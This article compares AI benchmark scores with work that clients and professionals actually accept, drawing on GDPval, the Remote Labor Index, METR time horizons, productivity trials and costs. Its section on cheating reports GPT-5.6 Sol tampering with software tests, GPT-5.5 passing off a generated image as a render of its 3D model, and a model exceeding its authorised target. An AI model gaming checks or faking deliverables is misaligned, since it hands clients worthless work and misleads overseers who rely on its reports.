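Since 2025, researchers have been giving AI systems real jobs and asking professionals whether they would accept the results. These trials come close to answering the question Carrier's commenter asked, because they measure accepted work rather than correct test answers. A system working alone has to get the whole job right, while a person using AI can discard a bad draft but has to spend time reading it first. How well systems do alone is therefore a poor guide to what people achieve with them, and vice versa.

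### Two tests of systems working alone

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test of the same name, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals compare the AI's result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

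At the launch in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or drawing 47% of the comparisons, according to CoinGeek. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored 38.8%. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, the figure that Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*.

OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI was testing its own products, and a gain in points doesn't show how often a client would accept the work.

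The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures acceptance more directly. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built it for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI, and describe it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They collected 550 projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had done and kept 240. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median price of $200 and an average of $633. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

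When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking of 10 November 2026 with 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project.

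The Center for AI Safety says the top score doubles every three months. That rate fits the past year well, but one more doubling would take the score to 83%, and a second would take it past the maximum of 100%.

A score of 100% is also too high a target. The standard is the freelancers' work, and the researchers had already removed projects of poor quality. If another equally good freelancer did the same jobs, judges would sometimes prefer the original. With no ties, the second freelancer would win only half the comparisons. Ties, and a standard based on what a client would accept, should raise that figure, perhaps by a lot. So 41.3% is probably closer to professional quality than it looks, and the 70.9% on GDPval is less impressive than it would be if an ordinary expert scored near zero.

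### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5% of RLI projects. Judges in both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the work assigned.

GDPval consists largely of office work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Many RLI projects require a 3D model, an architectural drawing, a video or a piece of music. To make these, a system must operate graphical software and then look at or listen to the result. On RLI, systems do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval. They do worst when many files must be consistent with each other, as when a model of a house must look right from every side.

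Project length doesn't explain the models' results on the RLI, even though its projects take people longer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models succeeded about as often on projects that took a person many hours as on short ones. They finished some coding jobs in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

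Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest several reasons why AI systems generally do better on tests than at useful work. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty based on what earlier AI systems could do rather than what people can do. Developers also sometimes train a system for a particular test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems that few people could attempt. But the same model failed to match a freelancer on four projects out of five.

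Among the newest models, though, one with a moderately higher test score has had far more work accepted. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026. Opus 5.5 had one more RLI project accepted than Astra, and Fable 5.2 had 48 more than Opus 5.5.

All-or-nothing judging could produce such a jump, because one failed part makes the whole project a failure. On a project with ten parts, raising the success rate per part from 85% to 91.5% doubles the share of completed projects, from 20% to 41%. Some of the jump may also come from differences in budget. In July the researchers allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text.

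### Partly right work

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested AI systems on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's scoring criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two newer ones in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

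A report that meets 65% of the criteria may still save an employee time, or it may take longer to fix than to write from scratch, particularly if the faults are hard to find. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a 2026 test based on projects lasting several weeks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by combining several emails, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

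How much work AI systems complete depends a great deal on how strict the test is. In the same summer, Berkeley researchers found that AI agents could complete about one in four assignments from working professionals, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

In research, doing the parts of a project is different from producing an acceptable whole. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each question. The papers' authors graded the results.

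The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. In terms of Shockley's hurdles for publishing a paper, the agents could do the work but had trouble recognising a worthwhile result.

Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers may judge an approach harshly because it differs from their own. The main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed. But the method has an advantage over most tests of AI research because the models could not have learned the unpublished answers in training, and the graders knew the questions better than any outside reviewer would.

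### How reliability changes the measured ability

METR, which also studied the AI research contest, describes a model's ability by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks come mostly from software, where longer tasks tend to be harder for AI.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. An employer who can tolerate failure half the time could therefore give the model jobs about ten times as long as one who needs 80% reliability.

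The two horizons also show something about why models fail. If Opus 4.5 were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes:

289 minutes × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 93 minutes

The real figure is less than a third of that. Some short tasks must therefore be hard for the model for reasons unrelated to their length, so cutting a long job into short pieces won't make every piece safe. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating success rate to the logarithm of task length. Extending this curve gives a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. The 7-second figure is too far outside the data to take literally, but many jobs need about 99% reliability.

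Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and later models have much longer horizons. They have also become harder to measure.

### Cheating and faked work

METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, had a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough, so the higher figure mainly shows how much of the model's apparent success came from cheating.

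The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. For an employer, the relevant figure is clearly the lower one, which counts cheating as failure. A program that passes its tests because the system tampered with them is worth nothing, and may be worse than one that fails its tests, because somebody might use it.

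In the RLI, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver photorealistic pictures of the result. It built a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from that model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file.

An automated judge passed more than twice as much of the newer models' work as human judges did. The Center for AI Safety built it from an advanced AI agent and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of the human judges. It then passed 18.8% of the work by Claude Opus 4.8, while human judges passed 8.3%, so at least 56% of the work it accepted should have failed. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 17.9% and 6.3%, so at least 65% should have failed.

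The automated judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress. But an owner can't rely on it to pick out the good attempts when a machine makes many. Judging a 3D model properly requires skill with software that the AI workers lack.

The newest models may cheat less. In a test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But this result comes from OpenAI and covers only one type of misbehaviour.

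### People working with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks from large projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%.

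The trial measured tools that are nearly two years old, so it no longer shows how AI affects programmers' work. It is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. That is a reason for caution about surveys in which staff estimate how much faster they have become, like the one behind Anthropic's fourfold figure.

METR started a follow-up in August 2025. Returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR concluded that its design no longer worked well, because many programmers had become so used to AI that they left out tasks they didn't want to do without it.

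If programmers kept tasks that AI helps with out of a trial, the trial would underestimate the benefit of AI. Suppose AI halves the time on half of all tasks and does nothing for the rest, so that it saves 25% of the time on average. If programmers keep half of the tasks that AI helps with out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 17%.

Studies inside companies avoid that problem because they count everything the programmers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had demanded a doubling of output. The developers' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, rose to 2.09 times their earlier level, so by that measure the company met its target. But someone still has to decide whether to accept each proposed change.

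Without a randomised comparison, it is also hard to say how much of the increase came from AI. Developers who know that managers are counting pull requests can split one change into two.

### Where the gain gets lost

Review is the most obvious bottleneck for the extra code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. If a team produces 2.09 times as many pull requests, all written by AI, and each needs 11.8% more rounds, its reviewers have about 2.3 times as many rounds to do.

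In a hypothetical team, programmers used to write 20 changes a week and reviewers could handle 24. With AI, the programmers write 42, more than twice as many. The reviewers can still approve at most 24, so the team's output rises by only 20% and the backlog grows by 18 changes a week. If a better AI helped the programmers write even more, the backlog would grow faster and output would stay the same.

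Teams can shorten the queue by reviewing less. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Most received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place, and people often directed the agents instead of assessing the code themselves. This may be harmless for small changes, but somebody has to fix any mistakes that get through, and a count of accepted changes will not include that work.

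Machines can also do some of the reviewers' work. At Google, developers used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. This helps, but far too little to offset a doubling of the code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026, summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity*) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

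If the two percentages apply to the same developers, each release now takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. By Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold increase in coding speed would produce 30% more releases if coding had been about 36% of the work, with the rest spent deciding what to build, testing it, fixing it and getting others to agree. That share is plausible, but it can't fully explain the gap between activity and releases, because AI also makes it easy to produce activity that nobody needed.

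The missing downloads suggest that people's limited time to try new software is another obstacle. A program can pass every review and still have no users, and faster review would not change that. The increase in useful software was probably smaller than 30%, though downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, since a program for a hundred hospitals may matter more than a game with a million players.

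When a company saves time by using AI, some of the work moves to people outside the company. In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers said that clients had asked them to fix or finish work produced by AI, and 28.7% said they had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the job more cheaply. A client who counts only the AI subscription will underestimate the cost of the finished work.

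### The price of an accepted job

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance on tests had been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies, they attributed about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms.

The latest releases continue the trend. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, matched the score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the costs as $1.01 for Sol and $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. Sol came out less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

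Models with the same score can also differ widely in price. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in September, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index but cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable, largely because it wrote about a third as much text. This is close to what the commenter meant by using intelligence more productively, at least on a test.

A client, however, pays for failed attempts as well. If a client tries an AI system first and hires a freelancer only when it fails, trying the AI saves money if:

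chance of acceptance × freelancer's fee > cost of the attempt + cost of checking it

The RLI's figures allow a rough calculation. The last column below is the most the researchers let each model spend, so the real average cost was lower. The limit for Fable 5.2 is an assumption, taken from Fable 5:

| Model | Accepted | Expected saving on a $633 job | Expected saving on a $200 job | Spending limit |
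|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 | $150 (assumed) |

If the models spent up to their limits, a client would have much money left for checking only with Fable 5.2, and only on the more expensive job. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 but would have been worse value. These figures hold only if a model is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects. A sensible client would give a model logos and sound effects, which it usually does well, and hire an architect for house plans.

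The RLI's own measure of savings gives higher figures because it counts a failed project as saving 0%, although a client who pays for a useless attempt and still needs a freelancer loses money.

As AI gets cheaper, checking becomes the larger part of the cost. At Fable 5.2's success rate, with $150 for each attempt and $50 for a person to check it, an accepted job costs $484. If the price of an attempt falls tenfold to $15, an accepted job still costs $157, about a third of the original amount. Raising the success rate to 80% at the original price would reduce the cost to $250, because fewer attempts and checks would be wasted.

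The most capable models can also be expensive on hard work. In the test based on projects lasting several weeks, Claude Fable 5 cost over $31 per task, compared with about 4 cents for the cheapest model. It met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, so the cost per fully successful task was over $1,000. A professional might charge more than that, but the employer would have to find the successful 3% among a lot of work that looked almost right.

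### Revenue as a measure of output

Customers' spending on AI reflects far more work than any trial can cover. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in August 2026 that AI companies' revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 17% per point. If revenue tracked the value of AI's work, more capable systems would be producing far more value, with no sign of the plateau that Carrier's argument depends on.

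The difficulty is that the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. Revenue that grows tenfold for every 15 points is then also revenue that grows tenfold a year, and the data can't show how much of the growth came from ability. In symbols, if *t* is time in years and *C* is the index score:

log₁₀(revenue) = constant + *a* × *t* + *b* × *C*

When *C* rises by 15 every year, the data show only that *a* + 15*b* = 1. If *a* is 0, better models explain all the growth. If *a* is 0.5, revenue would have grown about threefold a year even if the models had not improved, and a 15-point rise in ability would roughly triple it again.

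*a* is probably well above zero. Every year, companies learn where AI is useful, build it into their software and train their staff, while AI developers hire more salespeople and open more data centres. Causation also runs the other way, since revenue pays for the computing that makes the next model more capable.

Comparing models sold at the same time would help separate the effect of ability from the effect of time. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The tenfold rule would imply 36% more revenue for Astra. But Fable 5.1 scores higher on software engineering, by 167 to 164, so a company that buys AI mainly for programming might reasonably prefer it. A fair comparison would also require equal prices, contracts and reputation.

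Revenue can differ from output for the same reasons that salaries can. Competition may cut the price of a task by 90% without making the result less useful. Customers may also pay for a system they are only trying out. The index, like IQ, has no natural unit, so the shape of the curve depends on the choice of scale.

The results that separate measured performance from accepted work most clearly are these:

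| System or workers | Measured ability or activity | Accepted output | What stood between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks | 2.5% of freelance projects | Graphical software, and files that had to agree |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems | 20.8% of freelance projects | The same practical skills, which mathematics doesn't test |
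| Research agents (Kirgis and colleagues) | All the engineering for two research questions | Neither result | Making progress on an open question |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Half of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes | Four-fifths of tasks lasting 27 minutes | Reliability |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Time horizon over 270 hours with cheating counted | 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure | Cheating |
| Developers using AI (Demirer, Musolff and Yang) | Up to 180% more coding activity | 30% more releases, with no matching rise in downloads | Work other than coding, and demand |
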